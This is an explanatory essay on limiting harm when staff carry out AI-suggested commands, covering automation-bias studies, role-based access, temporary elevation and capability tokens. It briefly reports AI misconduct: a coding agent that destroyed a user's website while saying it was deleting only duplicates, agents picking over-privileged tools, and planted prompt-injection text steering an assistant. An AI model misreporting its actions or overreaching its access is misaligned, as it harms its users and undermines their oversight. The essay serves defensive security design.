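*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger experiments on how people review AI suggestions. Its 2,784 participants read tables from company reports and judged whether a supposed AI had extracted the correct figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers scripted the suggestions to control the errors. They varied whether the first three of the ten suggestions were right or wrong, whether participants had to supply a correction when they flagged an error, and whether good performance earned a bonus.

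Participants accepted more of the wrong suggestions when flagging an error meant extra work. Rejecting a suggested command usually means much more work for an engineer, who then has to find another way to fix the outage. The bonus had no consistent effect. That gives some reason to doubt that holding staff responsible for their changes will by itself make them check better, though losing a small bonus is very different from being blamed for an outage.

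Attitudes toward AI, measured in a survey a week before the task, predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic did. Participants who were more skeptical of AI caught more errors. Granting permissions based on such a survey would be a mistake, because staff would soon learn which answers to give. But the finding does mean that people in the same role can have catch rates far from the average.

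Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the trials where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public.

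These percentages look reassuring partly because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, they estimated that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed that advice. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, in about 45% of trials, and the cadets were no better than the public at avoiding this mistake. The experiment could not test errors of omission.

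The cadets' military and AI training may explain their advantage, but the comparison can't establish that. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were better at identifying aircraft in practice rounds, although their advantage persisted when the researchers adjusted for that difference.

#### Experts doing their own work

Experiments like these may exaggerate the problem, because most participants have little reason to care about the task. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of people who analyze data with an AI's help and tried to explain why their results on automation bias conflicted. Nine studies found evidence of it and four did not. Five of the nine gave unfamiliar questions, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, to online crowd workers, who earn more by working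 quickly.

All four studies that found no automation bias tested experts on tasks that matched their real work. Three other studies with well-matched experts did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker. The bias also appeared when researchers gave experts tasks unlike their usual ones. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

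This is a serious objection to applying the laboratory figures to professional engineers. There are few studies, and many of the experts in them were clinicians or teachers rather than people who run computer systems, but the pattern is plausible. A database specialist who asks an assistant about her own database has the knowledge and the motive to notice a bad answer.

The objection is weaker for the night engineer because, although she was a professional at work and cared about the result, databases were not her field. People tend to ask for advice about things they don't know well, so advised actions probably involve unfamiliar tasks more often than ordinary work does. If so, the same engineer might judge advice about the website reliably but advice about the database poorly, even though her role covers both.

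### From approving a command to typing it

None of these experiments measured advised actions in a live system. The catch rate there could be higher or lower, depending on how much people check when they make the change themselves and how much they can see as they make it.

People probably check more when they paste a command than when they approve an agent's prompt, because pasting takes more steps. An engineer also runs far fewer commands in an hour than an agent proposes, so habit should matter less. If Anthropic's figures apply at all, the 17% from early in a session is probably a better guide than the 5% from later on.

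The closest evidence on people with the time and tools to check comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 36 programmers to build short functions with a coding agent. Participants could read the agent's code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and edit the result. In some tasks, the code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that those tests covered only basic functionality.

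Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%, much better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test, although the tasks were very different. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the required tests, but the checks were often too general. One defect made a billing function ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants who missed a defect rarely suspected it, and in 79% of those cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

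Skill and time were both associated with better results. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. An engineer handling an alert at night, outside her specialty, is short of both skill and time. She also can't undo a test deletion on the live database, so she would need a test copy to do the kind of checking that helped these programmers.

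A person acting on AI advice may also have less to look at. The text of a suggested command does not reveal its effects, a weakness that Zhong and colleagues also found in approval prompts. An assistant normally explains the command, but if it has misunderstood the system, its explanation will be wrong in a way that makes the command seem sensible.

Someone who follows an AI's advice often has little besides the AI's own account with which to judge it. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it designed its classifier. According to its March post, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, because a persuasive justification could lead it to a wrong decision. When the company included the commentary along with the output of the agent's tools, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. This result may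 not fully apply to people, since an explanation can teach an engineer something she needs to know.

Ziadeh and Knoche note that people rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. Participants in the West Point experiment gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, so they had something to compare it with, whereas an engineer who asks an assistant what to do generally has no answer yet.

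The evidence does not justify a single catch rate for actions taken on AI advice. Engineers who follow advice probably check more than Anthropic's testers did, particularly in their own field. But even the programmers who could inspect and test everything missed most of the hidden defects. These experiments give a company little reason to assume, when it sets permissions, that staff will notice bad advice.

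Controls on the actions an agent proposes can also lead people to carry out those actions themselves on its advice. Some of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they would rather delete files or change system settings themselves than let an agent do it. Auto mode can have a similar effect because it never approves certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside service. Anthropic says a user who wants to go ahead must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Stopping to take over may make people think harder, but the classifier doesn't check commands they run themselves, so only their account's permissions limit what those commands can do.

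## Roles and temporary access

People often fail to notice when advice is bad, so the permissions on their accounts largely determine how much harm it can do. Large organizations mostly grant those permissions through roles. NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*, a now-archived project page, cites an estimate that most users in enterprises of 500 or more were using RBAC by 2010.

### How the system decides a request

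*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) formally described RBAC as an alternative to letting users decide who else may open the files they control. Ferraiolo and Kuhn pointed out that a company's data usually belongs to the employer, so access should depend on a person's function. A hospital can let a doctor prescribe medicine without letting the doctor pass that right to a nurse. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) built a family of models around the same idea, and *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) combined the two lines of work. The NIST model became a US national standard in 2004.

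The core of the model is four sets and two relations between them.

| Element | Meaning | At the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Users (U) | People with accounts | The night engineer |
| Roles (R) | Job functions | Website developer, database administrator |
| Permissions (P) | Approvals to perform an operation on an object | Delete a standby marker on the order database |
| Sessions (S) | Periods of work by one user, with some of that user's roles active | Her login that night |
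| User assignment (UA ⊆ U × R) | Which users hold which roles | She is a database administrator |
| Permission assignment (PA ⊆ P × R) | Which roles carry which permissions | Database administrators may delete standby markers |

The model never links a user directly to a permission. In a session s, the user has every permission attached to any active role:

perms(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s) }

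Here roles(s) can include only roles that UA gives to the session's owner.

When the night engineer logs in, the system opens a session and activates a default set of her roles. She enters the command that deletes the standby marker. The system treats this as an operation (delete) on an object (the marker) and checks whether any of her active roles permits that operation on that object. Her database administrator role does, so the system runs the command. If only her website developer role had been active, the system would have rejected it. Neither her reason for deleting the marker nor the source of the command affects the result.

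Ferraiolo and Kuhn's original permissions were more specific than the engineer's. Each was a "transaction", meaning a particular program bound to particular data. A bank teller entering a deposit and a supervisor correcting one may need the same read and write access to the same files, but they run different programs, so the bank can let the teller enter deposits but not correct them. The shop's database administrators, by contrast, can run almost any command.

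Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In Sandhu and colleagues' hospital example, the primary-care physician role inherits from the physician role, which inherits from the health-care provider role. Administrators don't have to list common permissions for each role, but any permission they add to a junior role also goes to every role above it.

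Constraints restrict how people may combine roles, usually to separate duties. A static constraint forbids anyone to hold more than a certain number of roles from a given set. Ferraiolo and colleagues give the example of a company where nobody may hold three of the four purchasing roles. A dynamic constraint limits which roles someone can have active at the same time. For instance, a person may be both a cashier and a cashier supervisor, but must drop the cashier role, which means closing the cash drawer, before approving corrections to it. Such rules are good at preventing conflicts of interest, but they do little to prevent mistakes like the night engineer's, which took one command under one role.

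### Why roles grow too broad

In their work on RBAC, Sandhu and colleagues wrote that a role can represent competence, like a pharmacist's, authority, or a duty that rotates among staff, like a shift manager's. The shop treats database administration as a rotating duty, although it requires competence. As a remedy, Sandhu and colleagues proposed prerequisite roles, which a person must hold before taking on another role. The shop could use one to limit the administrator role to members of the database team. It would then need a database specialist on duty every night, and everyone on the rota probably has the role because the shop wants to avoid that expense.

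A role has to include every permission that any of its holders might need. Users tell the administrator when a missing permission stops their work, but not when they have one they don't need. Splitting roles into narrower ones soon produces too many to manage. Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) explain in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that basing permissions on ten yes-or-no conditions could require 1,024 roles, one for each combination.

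A role's excess permissions are also easy to overlook. Under the 2001 proposal, a system must be able to list everyone who holds a role, but listing what the role permits is optional, because many well-accepted products could not do it. An administrator may therefore know who the database administrators are but have no easy way to see what they can do.

Published figures on unused permissions are several years old. Parkinson and colleagues, writing in October 2026, relied on the 2023 Microsoft analysis in which accounts used 1% of their permissions and on a 2022 study of GitHub workflows, which are automated scripts that build and test software. In that study, 99.8% of 447,000 workflows had more privilege than they needed. That figure counts scripts with even a slight excess, and it doesn't measure employees' permissions. The two results suggest that organizations rarely trim permissions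 closely, but they can't be used to estimate how much of a typical engineer's role goes unused.

### What AI advice adds to a role

Without help, a person can take only the actions that her roles allow and that she knows how to carry out. An assistant adds to the actions she knows, so she can use more of the access her roles give her. She may still not be able to use all of it, because the assistant may lack information about the company's in-house tools and may refuse to suggest some commands. But the night engineer learned how to delete standby markers from a single answer.

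AI systems may also recommend more powerful actions than a task requires. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 AI agents in 544 scenarios. Six agents chose an unnecessarily privileged tool more than 30% of the time. The agents were choosing tools for their own use, so the result is only weak evidence of what they would recommend to a person.

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes that an agent's reach should include the actions of other agents it can influence. He treats this as a measure of possible exposure and does not claim that influence amounts to control. His theory doesn't cover human staff, but it extends to them naturally. An assistant with no production access could still affect anything its users have permission to change. A company that reviewed only the assistant's credentials would wrongly conclude that it could not affect production.

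### A simple model of the risk

The expected harm from advised actions in a month can be written as a sum over every action a that staff have permission to carry out:

expected harm = Σ fₐ × wₐ × (1 − cₐ) × Lₐ

Here fₐ is how many times a month an assistant advises the action, wₐ is the share of that advice that is wrong, cₐ is the catch rate, and Lₐ is the loss when a wrong action runs. A better assistant lowers wₐ, and more careful staff raise cₐ. Removing the permission for an action takes it out of the sum, so it works even if nobody notices bad advice.

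Staff at a hypothetical company receive 200 suggested actions a month from an AI, and 2% of the suggestions are wrong. The staff catch 14% of the wrong ones, close to the rate for Anthropic's testers, and carry out everything else, including an average of 3.44 of the four wrong suggestions. If a tenth of those have a wide blast radius, the company makes a wide-reaching mistake about once every three months (0.344 a month). If temporary elevation stopped half of these mistakes, one would happen about every six months (0.172 a month).

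Suppose also that a wide mistake does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Wide mistakes then account for 92% of the expected harm, and halving them cuts the total by 46%, even though more than three ordinary mistakes still get through every month. This is a reason to restrict only a few dangerous actions. To halve the wide mistakes through vigilance alone, staff would have to raise their catch rate from 14% to 57%.

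The example applies the same error and catch rates to every action, but people may read a command more carefully when it looks dangerous. The least certain number is the share that elevation stops, set here at half, which depends on what happens between the request and the grant.

### Separate roles and fewer permissions

The shop could split the database administrator role into separate roles for reading logs and dashboards, diagnosing problems with live queries, and making changes. An engineer could hold all three and keep the most powerful one inactive until she needed it, as Sandhu and colleagues suggested. Keeping it inactive helps with slips, such as typing a command into the wrong window, but much less with bad advice. In their basic model, users decide for themselves when to activate a role, so an engineer who trusts the advice will activate whichever role the command requires.

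The diagnosis role also lets the night engineer check the AI's advice. With read access to the database's records, she could have looked up whether the standby still needed the old changes before asking for permission to delete anything.

Even read-only access carries risks. In *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) designed a system for security analysts who use AI to write queries. The AI proposes a query, and a separate program checks it against approved templates, limits its time range and the number of rows it returns, and runs it with read-only access. Without such limits, they warn, a query could expose sensitive data, run up costs or strain the system, and a misleading result could lead to a bad decision. They have not yet tested the design in a working security team, but the warning applies equally to an engineer who pastes in a diagnostic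 query she can't understand.

A company can also remove permissions that nobody uses, and cloud providers already sell tools that find them. If staff never used a permission because they did not know how, removing it enforces a limit that previously depended on their lack of knowledge.

Removing unused permissions works best before staff start using assistants. Afterwards, each advised action appears in the log as ordinary use, so the permission behind it starts to look necessary. Parkinson and colleagues argue that an agent's frequent use of a permission shows that the agent needs it, but not that it is safe for the agent to hold it permanently. The main drawback of removal is that some permissions matter only in rare emergencies. The right to restore a backup, for example, may go unused for a year and then be essential. Temporary elevation suits such permissions better than removal.

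### Temporary elevation from request to expiry

Under temporary elevation, the night engineer would start her shift without the administrator role. When the disk alert arrived, she would request the role on the order database for 20 minutes and give the alert as her reason. Depending on how sensitive the role was, the system would grant the request automatically, pass it to an approver or refuse it. If it granted the request, it would add her to the role with an end time and log her commands under that request. It would remove her from the role after 20 minutes, unless she gave it up sooner or someone revoked it.

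In the model, UA now changes with time. Ferraiolo and colleagues call the general aim "timely revocation of trust". In their design for agents, Parkinson and colleagues set shorter maximum periods for more powerful permissions, for example 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. They caution that revocation takes time to spread through a system and that commands already in progress will finish.

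The time limit protects well against someone who steals the engineer's password, since the account can do little for most of the month. It protects poorly against bad advice, because the engineer asks for elevation when she is about to run the command, so the mistake happens while she has access. Parkinson and colleagues concede that their limits restrict exposure rather than harm, because a disclosure can take seconds. For a permission whose misuse can't be undone, they would require approval for each use or forbid its use entirely.

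Temporary access can therefore reduce mistakes made on AI advice only through the request step. The engineer may reconsider when she has to ask, or an approver may refuse. The most dependable protection is to make the temporary role narrower than the old standing one. If the role available for a disk alert lets her enlarge the disk but not delete standby markers, the bad command fails whatever she and the approver believe. If the organization instead grants the full administrator role automatically, the request only delays the loss of the standby by a minute.

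An approver also needs information from a source other than the assistant. The engineer may well paste the assistant's explanation into the request as her reason, and the approver would judge the command by the same mistaken account that persuaded her. For agents, Parkinson and colleagues recommend basing explanations to approvers on facts held by the permission system itself. At the shop, the system could show the original alert, the databases that the role covers and the fact that the standby is offline. An approver who saw that the standby was offline would have a reason to ask about the marker.

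### AI origin as an attribute

A company could write access rules that apply only to actions an AI suggested. Access systems can already base decisions on attributes, which are facts about a user or a request, such as the user's job or the time of day. Whether an AI suggested the action could be another attribute.

Kuhn, Coyne and Weil describe a way of adding attributes to roles in which attributes can only remove permissions, so a user may do only what both the role and the attribute rules allow. Reviewers can still see from the role the most that anyone holding it could do, which keeps reviews simple. The design also reduces the number of roles needed. With ten conditions, four stable and six that change often, a company needs at most 16 roles and 64 rules instead of 1,024 of either.

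In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's 1992 model, a user can carry out a transaction only if the user's active role authorizes it, which leaves an organization free to add further conditions. Their example is a trainee who holds the supervisor role but can carry out only some of its transactions. An engineer following AI advice outside her field is in a similar position. A rule might let her make routine changes on that advice but require temporary elevated access before she deletes production data.

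Such a rule is weak because the system has to know where the idea came from. Kuhn and colleagues note that the parties must establish trust in attributes and agree on their definitions. A company can vouch that someone works there, but usually only the engineer knows whether she consulted an AI assistant. If the company asks her to tick a box when she has, she loses permissions in the middle of an outage by answering honestly. The engineers who most need the rule, those who are hurried or overconfident, also have the most reason to leave the box empty.

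Even a scrupulous engineer may not know whether a command counts as AI advice. She might write it herself after reading an AI summary of the manual, or get it from a colleague who got it from an assistant. At Meta, the advice arrived as an internal forum post labeled as AI-generated, but a colleague could have repeated its contents without the label.

The company could instead make its own assistant attach a marker to each command it suggests, and have the production system check for it. This would catch commands pasted directly from that assistant, but miss any that someone retyped, edited or got from an assistant on a personal phone. If marked commands faced tighter limits, staff would have a reason to switch to their phones, where the company could not record the advice.

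Staff's own reports of whether an action came from AI advice are a poor basis for restricting access. A box that staff tick when they act on such advice could be useful for research, because companies don't know how many advised actions go well. But staff will tick it honestly only if doing so doesn't disadvantage them, so a company can't expect reliable data from a box that it also uses to withhold permissions. It is safer to restrict dangerous actions whatever prompted them. This would also cover bad advice from colleagues and old wiki pages, but it would slow down experts who never asked an assistant.

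### Delay, routine approval and shared accounts

At the invented company, assume that a tenth of the sound suggestions also have a wide blast radius. Staff would then make about 20 elevation requests a month. If each took ten minutes, they would wait 200 minutes a month to prevent 0.172 wide mistakes, or about 19 hours for each mistake prevented. The wait is worthwhile if a wide mistake usually means days of lost orders and most requests concern planned work, but not if customers can't check out while the engineer waits. The company could grant requests automatically during a declared outage, or rely on break-glass access, but people under pressure also turn to an assistant during outages.

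Approvers would see about one harmful request in every 58, or one every three months. They would learn from the others that approving is safe. Parkinson and colleagues expect users who must approve agents' requests to allow broad increases in authority so that work can continue, and a manager woken at night has a similar incentive. Automatic approval at least avoids recording a human judgment that nobody really made. A company that chooses it has to rely on narrow roles, because nobody will be there to refuse a request.

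If elevation is too slow, staff may look for a way around it, most simply by sharing the password of an account that still has standing access. Sandhu and colleagues warned that constraints on roles work only if each account corresponds to exactly one person. When five engineers use one administrator account, the time limits no longer apply to them and the log doesn't show which of them acted, so the company would be worse off than when each engineer had her own broad role. Before introducing elevation, a company would need to make ordinary requests quick and to find and close the accounts that staff could share instead.

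Asking people to ration their own access has also proved awkward. In 2004, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed that intelligence staff spend tokens on access, with riskier access requiring more tokens. Later researchers added similar budgets to RBAC. According to Parkinson and colleagues, the designers worried that constant decisions would burden users and that users would spend the rest of their budget before it expired, and they found it hard to decide how much of the budget each task should use.

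### Task-sized permissions for people

Noyan argues that agents are the first users for whom it is practical to set permissions task by task, because their tasks arrive as text that a program can read. Noyan's program predicted the necessary permissions from each task description. Existing systems for temporary elevation instead grant a role for a period, without working out which permissions the task needs.

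The permissions needed for human work are harder to predict. The night engineer's alert described only a symptom. She might have needed to enlarge the disk, delete old logs or restart a stuck process, and she had to investigate to find out which. A program that read "disk almost full" would have to guess. Even with complete descriptions, none of the settings Noyan tried met his own standard for live use, which required the program to withhold a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks while rarely granting unnecessary ones. An engineer who found a permission missing during an outage would soon want her old role back.

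A single permission, to read any database, accounted for 34% of the risk-weighted excess that Noyan's program still granted. He concluded that splitting such permissions into finer ones would help more than improving the program. This may be the more useful lesson for human staff, since companies can split people's permissions without predicting their tasks. Companies can also copy the order of work in an example from Parkinson and colleagues, in which an agent reads a project's code to find a fault, requests write access only once it knows the fix, and gives up the access after six minutes.

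Noyan also warns that a program that sets permissions based on a task description will grant too much access if someone tampers with the description. An assistant's mistake could have the same effect. If the engineer lets the assistant write her request, it will ask for whatever permissions its advice requires, including the right to delete the marker.

Unlike in most human work, the exact command is already written when an engineer asks for elevation to act on an assistant's advice. Her task may have been vague when the alert arrived, but the system could now give her permission for that one command instead of a role.

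## Permission for one specific action

Permission for a single command can take the form of a capability, an idea from the 1960s. One of the best-known arguments for capabilities concerns a program that destroyed a billing file without breaking any access rule.

### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its customers could use a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.

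Tymshare's staff had also set up the compiler to count how often people used each language feature and save the counts in a statistics file in the directory SYSX. This required them to give the compiler a license to write to files in SYSX, which also contained BILL, the company's billing information file.

One user learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing data.

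The operating system applied its rules correctly. The user was allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own license, and no way to specify which it was using for each file.

Hardy went through the obvious fixes and found problems with each. The compiler could have rejected any output file in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could have rejected BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The system's developers then let a program choose between its two authorities before opening a file, but some programs soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

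### Is the engineer a confused deputy?

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a formal definition of the problem. A privilege (o, r) is the right to perform operation o on resource r, and Priv(X) is the set of privileges that X holds. A confused deputy occurs when, for some user U, deputy D and privilege (o, r):

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U)
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)
3. U sends a request to D
4. as a consequence of the request, D executes (o, r)

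At Tymshare, the user had no right to overwrite BILL, the compiler did, and the compiler overwrote it because of the user's request.

Now let U be the AI assistant, D the night engineer, and (o, r) the right to delete the standby marker. The assistant had no access to the database, but it chose what to delete. The engineer had access, and she deleted the marker because of the assistant's answer. The third condition is less clearly met, because she asked the question and the assistant only replied. If advice counts as a request, she meets the definition.

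The four conditions also describe harmless cases. A customer who pays by card causes a payment service to move money that the customer has no direct right to move. Gallo therefore adds that a deputy is confused only if the requester was not entitled to cause the action. Nobody at the shop had decided what the assistant was entitled to cause through the staff. The shop could let assistants prompt restarts but not deletions, although it can't reliably tell which commands came from an AI.

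The analogy also fails because an engineer can ask for reasons, check the database and refuse, whereas the compiler could not question why anyone would want debugging output in a file called BILL. She is therefore a better safeguard than the compiler, but the experiments on catching harmful actions suggest that she is not a dependable one.

In the ordinary sense, a confused deputy also serves someone else's purpose. But the assistant may have no purpose of its own, and the engineer deleted the marker to free disk space, which was her own purpose. The analogy is closer if an attacker has planted instructions in a page that the assistant reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats such instructions as a variant of the confused deputy problem, because the agent acts on untrusted text with the user's authority. An engineer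 who followed the resulting advice would be serving the attacker's purpose.

Gallo proposes that every step in a chain of requests should use only authority that was present at the start. This rule would not have stopped the engineer, because the chain started with her and her role already allowed the deletion. It would have helped only if she had limited herself to a smaller set of permissions before she read the advice.

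### Naming and authority together

*Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in a design for an operating system that would run many people's programs at once. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to one object and specifies what the computation may do with it, such as reading a block of data but not changing it. A computation can pass a capability to a subordinate computation with fewer rights, but never more.

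*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explains how this differs from ordinary access control. In most systems, a program names a file and the system separately checks whether the program's user may open it, so the name can come from one party and the authority from another. At Tymshare, the user supplied the name and the authority came from the compiler's license. In the engineer's case, the assistant supplied the marker's name and the authority came from her role.

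A capability both names a resource and grants the authority to use it, a property Miller and colleagues call "no designation without authority". With capabilities, the compiler would have held one for the statistics file and accepted another from the user for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to BILL would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

Capabilities also remove ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues compare to a world without keys, where doors open by themselves for anyone entitled to enter. The engineer had this kind of authority. A capability system would have required her to present a token for deleting that particular marker.

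Poorly designed tools can bring ambient authority back. Miller and colleagues warn against walking up to a door and trying every key. A command-line program that stored all of an engineer's tokens and tried each in turn would do the same thing, because a pasted command would run if any token allowed it. To avoid this, the engineer has to choose the token for a particular job before she sends the command.

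### Adding conditions to a token

On one computer, the operating system can protect the list of capabilities. Cloud services run across many computers, so they need tokens that can travel between them without anyone tampering with the permissions. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes such a token. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add conditions, called caveats, but nobody can remove them.

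The service that owns the resource keeps a secret key K. It gives each token a random identifier and signs it using HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the key. Each condition is then signed with the previous signature as the key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, condition 1)

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, condition 2)

The token contains the identifier, the conditions and only the last signature, s₂. To add a third condition, the holder signs it using s₂ as the key and replaces s₂ with the new signature. To remove the second condition, the holder would need s₁, which nobody can work out from s₂. The service knows K, so it can recompute the chain of signatures and compare the last one with the signature on the token. It then checks every condition against the request. In Birgisson and colleagues' tests, verifying a token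 in Python took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

A "third-party caveat" is a condition that requires the holder to obtain a signed statement from another service, for example that a certain user is logged in. The statement can expire within seconds, so the evidence stays fresh.

A macaroon is an access token that works for whoever presents it. Gallo points out that someone can use it outside the situation it was meant for unless a condition in the token prevents it. A token for production work should therefore name the engineer who may use it.

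### One restart of one replica

Suppose the shop also has a product database with two replicas, copies that answer customers' searches while the primary handles changes. At 02:10 the night engineer gets an alert that replica-2 is slow. The system issues her a token that allows one restart of replica-2 before 02:25 and works only from her account. She then asks the assistant what to do.

| Suggested command | Result | Reason |
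|---|---|---|
| Delete the primary database | Refused | Wrong operation and wrong target |
| Restart the primary database | Refused | Wrong target |
| Restart replica-2 at 02:14 | Runs | Meets every condition |
| Restart replica-2 again at 02:20 | Refused | She has used the token |

The deletion fails even if the assistant has convinced her that it is necessary, as long as she no longer has a role that lets her delete without a token.

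The limit of one restart is harder to enforce than the others, because a signature can't show whether someone has already used the token. The service has to record used tokens, and even that may not be enough. Suppose the restart succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. The engineer sees an error and requests another token, the system issues one with a new identifier, and the replica restarts a second time.

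In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, such as payments, and made the outcomes uncertain in four ways. The agents often repeated the request. A tired engineer with an unclear error message could easily make the same mistake. In the remedy they tested, the issuer keeps a lasting record of each approval and its remaining uses, so a repeated request leads back to the same record instead of a new permission. The service that carries out the action must also recognize a retry and return the earlier result.

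#### The last healthy replica

Now suppose that replica-1 failed at 02:05, and that replica-2 is slow because it is handling every search. The assistant knows only that replica-2 is slow, so it suggests a restart. The command meets every condition on the token and runs, and customers can't search until the replica comes back. One more condition would have prevented this:

healthy replicas other than the target ≥ 1

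The service would have counted zero and refused.

The service has to count the working replicas when the engineer runs the command, not when the service issues the token. If replica-1 had failed at 02:12, a count from 02:10 would have been out of date. Macaroons suit this case because the service checks their conditions at every request. If another system monitors the replicas, a third-party caveat could require a statement from that system that is only seconds old.

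*Insuring Every Action* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses tokens that include a fingerprint of the system data the decision relied on. If that data has since changed, the token can't be used for the original action. This could catch a change that nobody thought to write a condition for, if the fingerprint covers the relevant data. It could also block a repair because of a change that didn't matter.

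Even a live count can fail to prevent simultaneous restarts. If two engineers with tokens for different replicas used them at the same moment, each check could pass because the other replica was still healthy. To prevent this, the service would have to process restarts one at a time and count a restarting replica as unhealthy.

A more basic weakness is that someone has to think of each condition beforehand. A company that has once restarted its last healthy replica will probably add a condition against that, but the next harmful restart may interrupt a backup instead. A condition that should apply to every restart also fits better in the restart tool than in each token.

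### Wrong diagnoses

The token in this example stops the engineer from changing the wrong database, performing a different operation or repeating the restart. She can still act on a wrong diagnosis if the token allows the suggested remedy. If replica-2 is slow because its disk is failing, for example, it may not start again after the restart.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities have a similar limit in programs. Capabilities stop attacks like the one at Tymshare, in which the attacker supplies a target they could not change directly, but not attacks in which the attacker influences how the deputy uses a capability it already holds. In one of their examples, the attacker can't write to a protected location but controls a value that determines whether a trusted program writes 41 or 42 there.

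An engineer with a restart token is in much the same position. The assistant can't change what the token covers, but it can influence whether she uses it. The proof concerns programs and deliberate attacks, so it applies to people and honest mistakes only by analogy.

Rajani and colleagues also found restrictions under which capabilities prevent all such attacks. Roughly, trusted programs may never hold a capability for anything that the attacker wants to change but can't change directly. They concluded that these restrictions would make their programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. Equivalent restrictions on staff would stop engineers from changing anything important, so they couldn't repair much either.

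A single-action token protects against a bad suggestion only if the system doesn't base the token on that suggestion. At the disk alert, a token for exactly the command the assistant suggested would have let the engineer delete the standby marker once, within 15 minutes. The permission would have been as narrow as possible, but the shop would still have lost its standby.

### Who issues the token

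The most independent source of permission is a list that the database team prepares in advance for each type of alert. For example, the engineer might be allowed to restart a replica if it is slow, or enlarge a disk if it is full. The list reflects the judgment of people who know the system and had time to think. It covers only familiar problems, so a person would have to decide about anything else during the incident.

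Macaroons also let the engineer restrict her own access, because she can add conditions to a token without contacting the service. She could limit a broad token to replica-2 before asking the assistant for help, which would protect her from a pasted command with the wrong target. But if she kept the original token, she could go back to it once the assistant persuaded her that the limit was a mistake.

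Writing tokens is tedious, so companies will be tempted to have an AI do it. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for groups of AI agents, already uses trained models to infer authorization rules from plain-language requests. A similar system for staff could issue a token for a harmful action if the engineer's request repeated the assistant's mistake. Using a different model to write the tokens might not help if both models relied on the same outdated wiki page.

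Surapani and colleagues recommend treating a model's output as only an input to the authorization decision. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running AI agents, shows one way to do this. An agent can act only if it has a capability for the resource and the task's separate list of permitted effects allows the action. A company could do the same for its staff by having an AI draft the token while the database team limits what a token for each type of alert may allow. A mistake by the AI might then cause an unnecessary restart, but it could not authorize deleting the primary database.

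The names of the targets also need to come from a source other than the AI. The coding agent that destroyed Alexey Grigorev's website had told him that it was deleting only duplicates. A token limited to the duplicates would have protected the live site only if he had identified them without relying on the agent, such as by checking the creation dates in his cloud account.

### Taking a token back

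Circumstances can change within fifteen minutes. If replica-1 fails at 02:12, the person leading the response may want to cancel every restart token immediately. Miller and colleagues describe a way to revoke access granted through a capability, which is commonly believed to be impossible. The issuer gives the holder a capability for a go-between that forwards requests to the resource. To end the access, the issuer sets the go-between to stop forwarding. The holder keeps the capability, but it no longer works, and neither do any copies the holder passed on.

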